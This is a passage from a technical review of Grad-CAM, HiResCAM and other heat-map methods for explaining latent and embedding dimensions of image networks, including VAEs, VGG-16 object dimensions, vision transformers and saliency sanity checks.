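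The individual maps were also hard to read. For each dataset, Crabbé and van der Schaar examined the VAE with the least similar maps, which should have been the easiest case. One dimension responded to the inside of a square in one image and only to its edges in a similar image. Other dimensions were sensitive to one digit but not to a similar-looking one.

Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, confirmed these findings and then added a training penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels in the heat maps, which favours smooth maps. With this penalty, the correlation between the maps for handwritten digits clearly fell as β rose. They conclude that the maps of such networks are no longer hard to interpret. This conclusion seems too strong, because they measured only how much the maps differ, and inaccurate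 maps can differ just as much as accurate ones.

### Latent dimensions tied to a known attribute

A heat map is easier to judge if the researcher knows what its dimension should represent. In *Attri-VAE*, Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022) measured attributes of the heart in magnetic resonance images, such as the volume of the left ventricle and the thickness of its wall, and assigned each attribute to one latent dimension before training. The network had 64 latent dimensions, and they trained it on images from 70 patients and tested it on images from 30.

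An extra loss makes each assigned dimension follow its attribute. It compares every pair of scans in a training batch. If the two scans have attribute values a and a′, and latent values z and z′ on the assigned dimension, the loss for the pair is

|tanh(δ(z − z′)) − sgn(a − a′)|

The sign function sgn is 1 if the first scan has the larger attribute and −1 if it has the smaller one. Tanh maps the latent difference to between −1 and 1, and Cetin and colleagues set δ to 10. Suppose the ventricles in two scans hold 150 and 100 millilitres. Latent values of 0.4 and 0.1 give tanh(3) = 0.995 and a loss of only 0.005, but swapping the values raises the loss to 1.995. The loss therefore puts the scans in the right order without requiring the latent value to equal the volume. It also fixes the sign of the dimension, which is arbitrary in an ordinary VAE, so a rectified map shows what raises the attribute.

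Cetin and colleagues scored how well a single latent dimension predicts each attribute, with 1 as the maximum. Wall thickness scored 0.95, compared with 0.10 for the best-matching dimension of a β-VAE, and ventricle volume scored 0.89, compared with 0.14. Other dimensions still carried some of the same information. The gap in information between an attribute's best and second-best dimensions averaged 0.60, where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.02 for the β-VAE.

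To see what a dimension represents, Cetin and colleagues changed its value in small steps while keeping the others fixed, decoded each result, and displayed Grad-CAM maps alongside the decoded images. As the value for ventricle volume rose, the ventricle grew, and the map was brighter where the ventricle changed most, on the right side of the slice. Maps for texture attributes had fewer bright regions. The map for the unevenness of the heart muscle highlighted a darker area at the upper left. The researchers found the map for another texture attribute, the "inverse variance" of the ventricle, difficult to interpret or validate.

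A user can check the map against the decoded images, which show where a dimension changes the picture. This works for any VAE, even if its dimensions have no names, but it compares the decoder with the encoder, and the decoder may alter regions that the encoder never used. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) provides a second check that also uses the generating side. Its diffusion model receives the latent units through cross-attention, and the attention weights show which areas the model uses each unit to generate.

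The other check requires a known attribute. Ventricular volume has a definition and a location in the scan, so a map for that dimension would raise suspicion if it were bright far from the heart. If the dimension were unnamed, the same map might only lead a reader to interpret the dimension differently. The check was weak in this study because Cetin and colleagues trained the network on images of the left ventricle alone, so there were few wrong places for a map to highlight. They judged the maps by eye, and they cite earlier findings that such maps perform poorly on localization and repeatability in medical images.

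Some attributes have no location in the image. The dimension for the patient's sex had the highest score, 0.98, but changing its value made no visible difference to the decoded heart. Even when an attribute has a clear location, the encoder may rely on a different region. If larger ventricles usually had thinner walls, for example, the encoder could rank the scans by ventricle size from wall thickness. A map that highlighted the walls would then be accurate, but a user who expected it to highlight the ventricle would wrongly reject it.

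## Mapping the object dimensions of an image classifier

Cetin and colleagues decided what their assigned dimensions should represent before they trained the network. Mahner and colleagues instead took VGG-16 as it was, derived 70 dimensions from the way it compares images, and then asked people what the dimensions stood for. They wanted to compare the classifier with humans. Researchers usually do this by computing one number for how well the two agree about which images are similar, but that number doesn't show which properties they agree on. A set of dimensions can show this if people interpret them correctly. Mahner and colleagues checked the interpretations in three ways, one of which was the heat maps.

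### Simulated choices

The photographs come from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object. Mahner and colleagues took 13 photographs of each kind, 24,102 in all, and recorded VGG-16's 4,096 penultimate-layer activations for each one. They then simulated the odd-one-out task that human participants do. For any three photographs, they computed the dot product of the activations for each pair, treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar, and chose the remaining photograph as the odd one out.

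Suppose the penultimate layer had only three activations: (2, 1, 0) for a wineglass, (2, 0, 1) for a window and (0, 1, 3) for a rug. The dot product is 4 for the wineglass and the window, 3 for the window and the rug, and 1 for the wineglass and the rug, so the rug is the odd one out. But if all the rug's activations were twice as large, the window and the rug would have a dot product of 6, and the wineglass would be the odd one out. The dot product depends on how strong the activations are as well as how similar they are, so some dimensions may partly reflect how strongly a kind of photograph activates the layer.

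The 24,102 photographs form about 2.3 trillion possible triplets. Mahner and colleagues drew 20 million of them at random, or roughly one in 117,000, which still puts each photograph in about 2,500 choices. They then fitted the dimensions with VICE, starting from 150 and pruning the unnecessary ones.

Because the result depends on the random starting point, they repeated the fit 32 times and kept the run whose dimensions reappeared most reliably in the others. They used half the objects to find each dimension's closest match in the other runs and the rest to measure how strongly the two correlated. Using the same objects for both steps would have inflated the correlations.

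The selected run has 70 dimensions, which capture 84.03% of the variance in the similarities between images. Heat maps of these dimensions cannot explain the other 16%, which is also part of how VGG-16 compares photographs.

### Names for the dimensions

Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions, giving each one up to five labels. For each dimension, they saw a grid of 30 photographs. The top row showed the photographs with the highest values, and the rows below went down in steps to the 32nd percentile. The labels therefore describe roughly the top third of the photographs. Participants could not see, for example, whether many animals had low values on a dimension that looked like "animals".

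Two experts from the laboratory also rated every dimension, without knowing whether it came from the network or from people. They classed each as visual, semantic (about what an object is or what people know about it), a mixture of the two, or unclear. They agreed on 81.86% of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. Only 6 of the 70 network dimensions and 5 of the 68 human ones were unclear. The clearer difference was that human dimensions were mostly semantic, whereas more of the network's were visual, such as "round" and "green", or mixed. Mahner and colleagues found the same tendency in other networks, although it was weaker in CLIP.

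Heat maps are easier to check for visual dimensions like "green", because anyone can see whether the highlighted region is green. A map for a dimension like "food-related" is harder to judge, since a plate, a fork or a tablecloth could all reasonably contribute.

### The heat maps

The heat maps explain the predictions of the ridge-regression readout described earlier, whose R² exceeded 75% for every dimension and 85% for most. At an R² of 75%, the typical prediction error is half the dimension's standard deviation across images, and at 85% it is about 39%. If the readout predicts "transparent" partly from the tables that transparent objects tend to stand on, an accurate map for that dimension will include the table under a glass.

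The published figure shows heat maps for three dimensions and three photographs, including ones of a torch and a wineglass. Different dimensions highlight different parts of the same photograph, and Mahner and colleagues report that these parts contain relevant information and fit the labels people gave. They infer that the penultimate layer makes it possible to distinguish parts of the image that differ in functional importance. On this reading, different combinations of the layer's 4,096 activations carry information from different functional regions of the image, even though the activations have no positions.

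That is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence for it. Mapping 70 dimensions in 24,102 photographs would give about 1.7 million heat maps, and the article presents a handful as examples, without a score. Readers can't tell how often the maps of two dimensions differ this clearly, or how often the bright region fits the label. Researchers could test this by showing people several maps of the same photograph, each for a different dimension, and asking which one belongs to a given label. If people did no better than chance, the maps would mostly be showing where the object is.

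Kämmer, Kroner and Hebart (2025), in *Interpretable prediction of human fixations from behavior-derived representational dimensions*, used maps of single dimensions to predict where people look in photographs. They used a readout from a CLIP network to predict the values of 49 dimensions that an earlier study had derived from human choices. They made the maps without Grad-CAM, by repeatedly covering random parts of a photograph and recording how the predicted values changed. For each photograph, they combined the 49 maps, weighting each by its dimension's predicted value, and compared the result with a map of where people looked.

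On a set of 1,003 natural scenes, the combined maps had an area under the ROC curve of 0.78. An older saliency model scored 0.77, and the gaze map of another image, chosen at random, scored 0.68. On a version of the measure that corrects for people's tendency to look at the centre, the three scored 0.61, 0.62 and 0.50.

These scores do not show that the maps are faithful, because people may look at a region for reasons unrelated to any of the dimensions. The results for individual dimensions are more useful because they indicate that the maps differ from one another. Maps for "animal", "fire" and "baby" predicted gaze better than maps for "furniture" and "flat pattern", and maps for some dimensions predicted it worse than chance. If all 49 maps of a photograph were nearly the same, they would have predicted gaze about equally well. No comparable result exists for the VGG-16 maps of Mahner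 and colleagues.

### What the description of the method leaves open

The article by Mahner and colleagues does not give enough detail to reproduce the heat maps. According to the figure caption, the maps use the gradients of the penultimate features. But the penultimate layer has no spatial grid, and the gradient of dimension j with respect to its m-th activation is the readout weight Rⱼₘ, which is the same for every photograph. The backward pass must have continued to a convolutional layer to produce a spatial map.

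The article does not name that layer. The obvious candidate is the last convolutional layer, which has a 14 × 14 grid. VGG-16 shrinks this grid to 7 × 7 before the first fully connected layer, and a program could just as easily take the maps from there. Each cell would then cover four times as much of the photograph.

The formula is also uncertain. In the methods section, Mahner and colleagues write that they "aggregated the gradients across all the feature maps in that layer" to get an average gradient, and that this gave the two-dimensional map. Taken literally, the map would be

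B(p) = (1/K) Σₖ ∂eⱼ/∂Aₖ(p)

where K is the number of feature maps. Whereas standard Grad-CAM averages the gradients over positions, the literal version averages them over feature maps and does not use the activations at all.

The two versions can disagree completely. Take the earlier example with two channels, one for thin curved edges and one for woven cloth. The first has activations of 0 and 4 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row, and the second has 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The gradients for the second channel below are one possible set that averages to −0.2:

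| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, first channel | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gradients, second channel | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Literal version, B | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Standard Grad-CAM, unrectified | −0.6 | 2 | −0.2 | 1 |

The literal version is brightest at the bottom left because a small increase in both channels there would raise the dimension the most, even though the first channel is inactive at that position. The standard map is negative there because the only active channel has a negative weight.

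In a network that ends in global average pooling, the gradient in each channel is the same at every position, so the literal version would give a uniform map. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers let the gradient vary between positions, so either version would give a map with some structure.

The sentence may just be a loose summary of ordinary Grad-CAM, which Mahner and colleagues cite as an established technique. But they also don't state in the methods section whether they set negative values to zero or how they scaled the colours.

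Mahner's overview of the released code, *Core Object Dimensions of Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, explains how to simulate the choices and fit the dimensions. It refers readers to a separate guide and a configuration file for each experiment. The overview does not mention Grad-CAM, so anyone who wants to reproduce the maps should check the scripts for the layer and formula and report both with the results.

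Using dimensions from convolutional layers would have avoided some of the uncertainty. Mahner and colleagues also derived dimensions from three convolutional blocks of VGG-16, after averaging each feature map over its positions. A linear readout from the last block's averages would bypass the fully connected layers, so the values in each Grad-CAM map would sum exactly to the predicted value minus the bias. But these dimensions tended even more towards visual properties than those from the penultimate layer, so the maps would not explain the same dimensions.

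### Images generated to maximize a dimension

A heat map shows where in a photograph the evidence for a dimension lies, but not which features of that region matter. For their second check, Mahner and colleagues generated new images with the highest possible value on one dimension. They used StyleGAN-XL, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. Changing the latent code instead of the pixels keeps the result looking like a photograph.

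They first generated 100,000 images from random codes, predicted the dimensions of each one with VGG-16 and the readout, and kept those with the highest values on the chosen dimension. They then improved the codes v of these images by gradient descent, minimizing

L(v) = −α ŷⱼ − β log p(ŷⱼ | z)

Here ŷⱼ is the predicted value of dimension j, z is the list of penultimate activations for the generated image, and α and β weight the two terms. The first term rewards a high value of ŷⱼ, and the second rewards an image that is specific to dimension j rather than one that also scores highly on many other dimensions. Only the latent code changes, while the generator, VGG-16 and the readout stay fixed.

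If p is a softmax over two dimensions, an image with values of 4 on the target dimension and 3 on the other has a p of 0.73, while an image with values of 3 and 0 has a p of 0.95. When α and β are both 1, the losses are −3.69 and −2.95, so the first image has the lower loss. Raising β to 5 changes the losses to −2.43 and −2.76, so the second image has the lower loss. The generated pictures therefore depend on the balance between α and β as well as on the dimension.

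The method produced images with high predicted values, and their visible properties appeared to match the labels. This supports the labels to some extent, since the generator had no access to them. But the predicted values again come from the readout, and they can't be checked against original values because the generated images were never part of the odd-one-out choices. The optimization also searches only for the maximum, so if a dimension responds strongly to animals and slightly less strongly to cages, all the generated images may show animals.

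### Edited photographs

Heat maps and generated images can't easily separate properties that tend to occur together. If a white toilet has a high value on a dimension labelled "white", the heat map may cover the toilet, but the same map would appear if the dimension responded to smooth curved surfaces or to bathrooms. The third check was to change one property of a photograph and see how the predicted dimensions responded.

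Mahner and colleagues give examples in which they edited the colour, an object's shape or the background. The results largely matched their expectations, with specific rises or falls in the dimensions that seemed to represent the changed properties.

This is the most direct of the three checks because it changes the image and measures the effect. A colour edit also tests something a heat map cannot, since the object keeps its position and shape. However, a few hand-picked edits can only show that a dimension responds to the expected property in those photographs. They can't rule out that it also responds to a property nobody thought to change.

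### Comparison with human dimensions

Mahner and colleagues derived 68 human dimensions in the same way, from 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about one photograph of each of the 1,854 kinds of object. To compare the human and network dimensions overall, they used each set to reconstruct the similarity of every pair of objects. The two sets of similarities were moderately correlated, at 0.55.

They then matched each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated best with it. The best matches reached r = 0.80, but only for a few dimensions, and the correlations declined gradually from there. Even at r = 0.80, two dimensions share only 64% of their variance. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in its similarity to the human judgments, so the overall agreement did not come from the few good matches alone.

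For each matched pair of dimensions, Mahner and colleagues also picked out the photographs with high values on both and those with a high value on only one. The photographs with high values on both looked as expected, but the others showed that the dimensions had different meanings. Humans gave consistently high values to animals on the animal dimension, including some for which the network's value was very low. The network's dimension also had high values for things that are not animals, such as natural objects, cages and mesh. Similarly, the human dimension for string-like things was limited to string-like objects, while the network's included others, perhaps because it responds to thin, curvy shapes in general.

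It is unclear why cages and mesh score highly. One guess is that the network learned from photographs of animals behind bars or wire. Another is that mesh and fur both have a fine, repetitive texture. Some of the mismatch could also come from the task. People choose between objects they recognize, so they can treat a barely visible animal as an animal, whereas the network's choices depend entirely on its activations for that photograph.

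### Why the heat maps did not reveal the mismatch

Mahner and colleagues took this result as evidence that their visualizations were limited. The heat maps, generated images and edits had all supported the labels, and only the comparison with humans showed that the labels were partly wrong. Mahner said in *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* (2025), a news release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, that "all of these strict tests indicated very interpretable dimensions" and that standard techniques would have missed the problem with the animal dimension.

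For example, the "animal" dimension might be high for 60 of 100 animal photographs and for 20 of 100 other photographs. A researcher who draws heat maps for ten of the 60 may find the animal highlighted every time. All ten maps could be accurate, but they would not reveal the 40 animal photographs with low values or the 20 other photographs with high ones. Finding those photographs requires comparing the dimension's values with an independent judgment of which photographs show animals. The human dimension provided that judgment.

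The mismatch shows that a researcher can't confirm a label by drawing maps only for photographs that fit it. It does not show that the heat maps were inaccurate. The human comparison also used the original values of the dimensions, while the heat maps explain the readout's predictions. Before using a map to explain a high value for a photograph of a cage, a researcher would need to check that the predicted value is high too.

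Heat maps might be more useful once the comparison has found the exceptions. If a photograph of a cage has a high predicted value for "animal", its map could show whether the high value comes from the bars, the background or a small animal inside that the researcher overlooked. If a photograph of an animal has a low value, a two-colour map could show whether part of the picture lowers the value or hardly anything raises it.

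### Which dimension decided a choice

With 70 dimensions, a researcher also needs a way to decide which maps to draw. Mahner and colleagues measured how much each dimension matters for an odd-one-out choice by removing one dimension at a time and recording how the predicted probability of the choice changed.

In the earlier example with two dimensions, "transparent" and "animal", a wineglass had the values (2, 0), a window (1.5, 0) and a cat (0, 2). The model picks the cat as the odd one out with a probability of 91%. Without "transparent", all three dot products are zero and the probability drops to 33%. Removing "animal" instead leaves the probability at 91%, because no two of the objects share that dimension. It is therefore worth drawing the "transparent" maps of the wineglass and the window to explain this choice.

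Mahner and colleagues repeated the calculation for 10 million triplets. The most relevant dimension was usually semantic for humans, while visual and mixed dimensions were more relevant for VGG-16. In a sizable share of triplets, humans and VGG-16 picked the same odd one out based on very different dimensions.

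## When the heat map misstates what the network used

Grad-CAM explains the network by simplifying it, so its heat map can highlight regions of a photograph that don't affect the chosen dimension or miss regions that do.

### What averaging the gradients loses

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image. One weight is enough when the network averages its feature maps before computing the dimension, because every position then counts equally. But a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position of every feature map, so the same pattern can raise a dimension in one corner of the image and have no effect in another.

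Take one channel with two positions, and a dimension that uses only the left one:

e = 2 A_left + 0 A_right

If the activations are 1 on the left and 3 on the right, e is 2, and all of it comes from the left.

| | Left | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient times activation, position by position | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a feature map has one channel and two positions, with activations of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and the embedding dimension e is twice the left activation, so e = 2. The gradients are 2 on the left and 0 on the right. They average to a channel weight of 1, so the Grad-CAM map is the same as the feature map, (1, 3). The map is brightest on the right, which has no effect on e, and its values add up to 4, twice the value of e. Raising the right activation to 300 would make the right side of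 the map a hundred times brighter without changing e. Multiplying each gradient by the activation at the same position gives (2, 0), which correctly attributes all of e to the left.

For each channel, the sums of the two maps differ by Z times the covariance between its gradients and its activations. Here the covariance is −1 and Z is 2, which accounts for the difference between 2 and 4. If the covariance is zero, the sums agree, but individual positions can still be wrong. Averaging the gradients can also remove heat that should be there. This happens with the latent dimension that rises as a square moves to the right, because its positive and negative gradients cancel.

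### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin proposed the position-by-position version under the name HiResCAM. For dimension j the unrectified map is

Hʲ(p) = Σₖ [∂eⱼ/∂Aₖ(p)] Aₖ(p)

HiResCAM uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM but doesn't average them, so it needs no extra passes through the network. In the earlier example with one channel for thin curved edges and one for woven cloth, Grad-CAM gave −0.6 and 2 in the top row and −0.2 and 1 in the bottom row. With the gradients from the comparison of the two formulas, HiResCAM gives −1.5 and 3.2 in the top row and 0.4 and 1.2 in the bottom row. The bottom-left value changes sign because the cloth channel's gradient is positive at that position but negative on average.

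HiResCAM is exact if a single linear layer connects the last feature maps to the dimension:

eⱼ = bⱼ + Σₖ Σₚ wⱼₖ(p) Aₖ(p)

The gradient at each position is then the weight wⱼₖ(p), and summing Hʲ over all positions gives eⱼ − bⱼ. Grad-CAM has this property only if the weights are the same at every position, in which case the two maps are identical.

VGG-16 does not meet the condition. Two fully connected layers, separated by a ReLU, lie between its feature maps and its penultimate layer, and Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for networks with more than one fully connected layer. The property still holds in part, because for a given photograph each ReLU either passes a number on or blocks it, so the layers above the feature maps behave like a linear function as long as the activations change only slightly. The HiResCAM map therefore sums to the dimension's value minus a constant from the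 biases. But that constant differs between photographs, and the linear function stops applying once a change is large enough to switch some ReLUs on or off, as removing a whole object would probably do.

To measure the averaging error, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without global averaging. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both with the ResNet. The distance for HiResCAM was zero for every class, which follows from the proof.

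Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, averaging 31.8% for the ResNet, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps mostly found the Grad-CAM maps larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM map larger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM map larger 14%, but the pattern reversed for potted plants. A researcher who chose a method by how its maps looked would therefore tend to choose the less accurate one. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had used the heart and body wall to find lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

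### Heat where the network cannot see

The averaging error is easiest to demonstrate in a network that has no access to part of the image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, first analysed a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and drew all other weights at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. They proved that the average Grad-CAM value at a position p, over all random draws, is at least

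[(V − 20)/√V] · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

Here V is the number of filters, the feature maps are h × w before pooling and h′ × w′ after, and ‖m‖ is the norm of the vector of pixel values under the filter at p. With more than 20 filters, the average is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including the half that cannot affect the output.

The average is positive because of the ReLU. A random channel weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so the map averages zero before the ReLU, which then sets the negative values to zero. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM can highlight an unseen region, but not how often this happens in a trained network.

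Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 by removing the last max pooling and permanently setting the first fully connected layer's weights to zero for the bottom 9 of the feature grid's 14 rows. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no influence on the output. After training on ImageNet, the network's top prediction was right for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

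They tested it on 100 composites of two photographs of the same kind of animal, one above the other, and on 100 generated pictures of one animal stacked on another. In both sets, the lower animal was mostly in the unseen strip. They divided the length of the part of the map in that strip, treated as a list of numbers, by the length of the whole map:

| Method | Composites | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
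| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM puts much less heat in the strip than a uniform map, which would score 49% on this measure, but it should put none there. The network applies the same filters at every position, so the lower animal activates the same channels as the upper one, and Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight that applies to both animals. HiResCAM scores zero because the gradients in the masked rows are zero.

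### From class scores to dimensions

Both proofs apply unchanged to embedding dimensions. Draelos and Carin's proof uses one row of the last layer's weights, which can compute either a class score or a dimension. The row could also be a readout fitted to all positions of the last feature maps, and HiResCAM would then be exact for the value the readout predicts. For VGG-16, such a readout has about 100,000 weights instead of 4,096, so fitting it would need more images or a stronger penalty. The theorem of Taimeskhanov and colleagues concerns a single output with random weights, and that output could be a dimension.

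Both teams measured the error only for class scores, so it could be larger or smaller for an embedding dimension. Training on randomly cropped and mirrored photographs, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did, should push a classifier to treat a pattern similarly wherever it appears, which keeps the gradients of a class score from varying too much across the image. A dimension like "transparent" may inherit some of this uniformity from the layers it shares with the class scores. A latent dimension that encodes an object's position has to respond differently depending on where the object appears.

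If Mahner and colleagues used the standard Grad-CAM formula, their VGG-16 maps may have the averaging error. Anyone who repeats the analysis can compute both the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the same backward pass. Regions that are bright in the Grad-CAM map but dark in the HiResCAM map are suspect.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also avoids averaging, in networks that label every pixel. It combines gradients for individual positions with evidence from changing whole regions of the image. Changing regions doesn't rely on a local linear approximation, but it requires another run of the network for each region.

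### Gradients that vanish

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both multiply activations by gradients, so both give a blank map for a dimension that a ReLU has set to zero, because its gradient is also zero. In a sparse autoencoder, this affects most features in any given image.

Targeting the value before the ReLU restores the gradient, but the map then describes a number that later layers never receive. If that number is −3, the bright regions raised it, but not enough to lift the ReLU's output above zero. The negative regions are more informative because they show what kept the dimension at zero.

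A linear readout has a subtler version of the problem. Suppose the readout for "transparent" gives one of the 4,096 penultimate numbers a weight of −1, and the glass in a photograph keeps that number at zero. This prevents the "transparent" value from falling. But if the number's input is well below the threshold for raising it above zero, a small change to the glass doesn't alter the number, so the map omits this effect.

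A dimension can also level off at a maximum value. For example, if e = min(1, A_left + A_right) and both activations are 1, then e is 1 and a small change to either activation has no effect. Both maps are therefore blank, even though removing both activations would reduce e to zero.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes integrated gradients as a remedy. The method averages the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. If both activations rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so each side gets 0.5 and the map correctly adds up to 1. The method requires a forward and a backward pass at every step along the path. The result also depends on the baseline. For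 example, a black image would not be neutral for a dimension that represents dark objects.

Ablation-CAM doesn't use gradients. It switches off one feature map at a time and sets the channel weight to (y − yₖ)/y, where y is the original score and yₖ is the score without map k. In the example, switching off the only channel lowers e from 1 to 0, so the weight is 1 and both sides get the same heat. The method needs one forward pass per channel, or 512 for the last layer of VGG-16, and still has the weakness of using a single weight for each channel. Dividing by y is also a problem for embedding dimensions, because a value near zero inflates all the weights and a negative value reverses their signs. Using the difference y − yₖ alone would be better.

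### Blank maps from the final ReLU

A Grad-CAM map can be blank even when the gradients have not vanished. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) shows an almost uniformly dark map for a silicon wafer with a clearly visible defect at its centre. The paper attributes such maps to the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM, which sets the whole map to zero if the weighted sum is negative everywhere.

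A dimension with a large bias can easily have a blank heat map. If the dimension's value, e, is 5 minus the average of one feature map, and that average is 2, then e is 3 and every active position has lowered it. Rectification sets these negative contributions to zero, so the heat map is blank even though the photograph caused the whole drop from 5 to 3.

The channel weights show which problem has occurred. If they are all zero, the gradient has vanished. Otherwise, the unrectified map will show what the ReLU removed. Keeping that map requires no extra computation, but readers then have to interpret two colours, and negative regions are harder to explain to someone who expects a heat map to show only what mattered.

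In another wafer picture from the same study, the brightest area was in the lower left corner, far from the defects in the middle. The researchers took this to mean that the gradient had failed to locate the defects. It could also mean that the network used the corner, and the heat map alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Cells that depend on more than their own patch

In the masked VGG-16, HiResCAM's enlarged maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but only the bottom 24% had no effect on the network's output. The 37% in between influenced the output through unmasked cells higher up, because each cell takes input from a much wider area than the patch directly beneath it. HiResCAM divided the score correctly among the cells, and the error arose when the program enlarged the grid.

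Grad-CAM also assumes that each cell depends only on its own patch of the photograph. Zhang and Günther avoid this assumption by continuing the gradients back to the pixels. Their method changes the photograph step by step to alter the network's output and uses the accumulated changes as the heat map. The resulting maps are finer, but each requires many passes through the network, and the pixel changes may be unlike anything in real photographs because the procedure comes from earlier work on attacking networks.

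### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no feature maps, so to use Grad-CAM on one, a program drops the class token and arranges the patches' lists of activations in a grid, with each position in the lists serving as a channel. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a similar method to transformers and found that most do not fully specify how they apply it. The map's meaning depends on where the program takes the activations from, and they list six possible places in a single transformer block, including the tokens before self-attention, the attention weights themselves and the tokens after the block's final layers.

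Many transformers compute the embedding from the class token alone. After the last self-attention step, patch activations no longer affect the class token, so the gradient of an embedding dimension with respect to them is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. The map has to use activations from an earlier point, such as the input to the last block's self-attention. The pytorch-grad-cam library commonly uses the normalized tokens at that point.

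If the network instead averages the patch tokens, the map adds up to the dimension's value, as it does for averaged feature maps. But the map divides that value among tokens, and Wall and colleagues note that repeated self-attention weakens the link between a token and its place in the picture. Tokens from an earlier layer preserve more of the location, but Grad-CAM then has to approximate more non-linear layers.

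Some patch tokens lose almost all connection to their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes tokens with unusually large activations that contain more information about the whole image and less about their own patch than ordinary tokens do. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that these tokens tend to appear in uniform background areas. Because Grad-CAM multiplies by the activations, such a token can create a bright spot on an empty patch of sky. Normalizing the tokens first makes their activations similar in size, but the sky token still contains information about the rest of the image.

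The 2023 study added a few extra tokens, called registers, where the network can store global information, and discarded them at the end. The network must be trained with the registers, so this method is of little use for explaining an existing network. The 2025 study found a small set of neurons that create the large activations and redirected those activations to an extra token added at test time. The network performed about as well as one trained with registers. The heat map then describes a slightly altered network, so a researcher should check that the dimension's value has stayed the same.

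The cause is still under study. To test whether the class token passes global information back to the patches, *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) restricts that flow.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM rarely produced good maps on transformers, and that the attention block that produced a coherent map varied between images. A researcher who searches the blocks for the most convincing map is therefore likely to find one, regardless of which image regions the network used. The paper also tests gradient-weighted attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to trace information back to the patches, and describes it as a partial solution to the mixing.

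### Randomization tests

These errors may not be visible in a finished map. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement for any method, which is that its heat map should change if the network does. In their main test, they replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones, starting at the class scores and working down to the first layer. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorizing the training images.

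Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed. Its maps hardly changed as the network lost everything it had learned, and they looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which involves no network.

Grad-CAM did not clearly pass on every measure. By structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did. This may be partly because Grad-CAM maps are smooth, and two smooth blobs can look alike even if they come from different weights.

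Later work questioned what the tests measure. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that if a picture contains only one object, a random network's map may highlight it too, so the trained and random networks' maps can agree even when the method has no fault. They put two ImageNet pictures side by side and trained a network to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant picture for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it passed the test. They did not try Grad-CAM, but the objection applies to it too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the test's outcome also depends on how one randomizes the weights.

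Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with these checks. A heat map of random noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Also, strong activations in the layers below tend to dominate the output even after the layers above become random. They proved this for a single neuron with random weights. If it has two equally large groups of inputs, one at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution.

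Randomizing only the layers above the last feature maps changes Grad-CAM's channel weights but leaves the feature maps as they were, so even a perfect method should produce maps that somewhat resemble the originals. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether a map responds to the network's weights at all, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank the methods that pass.

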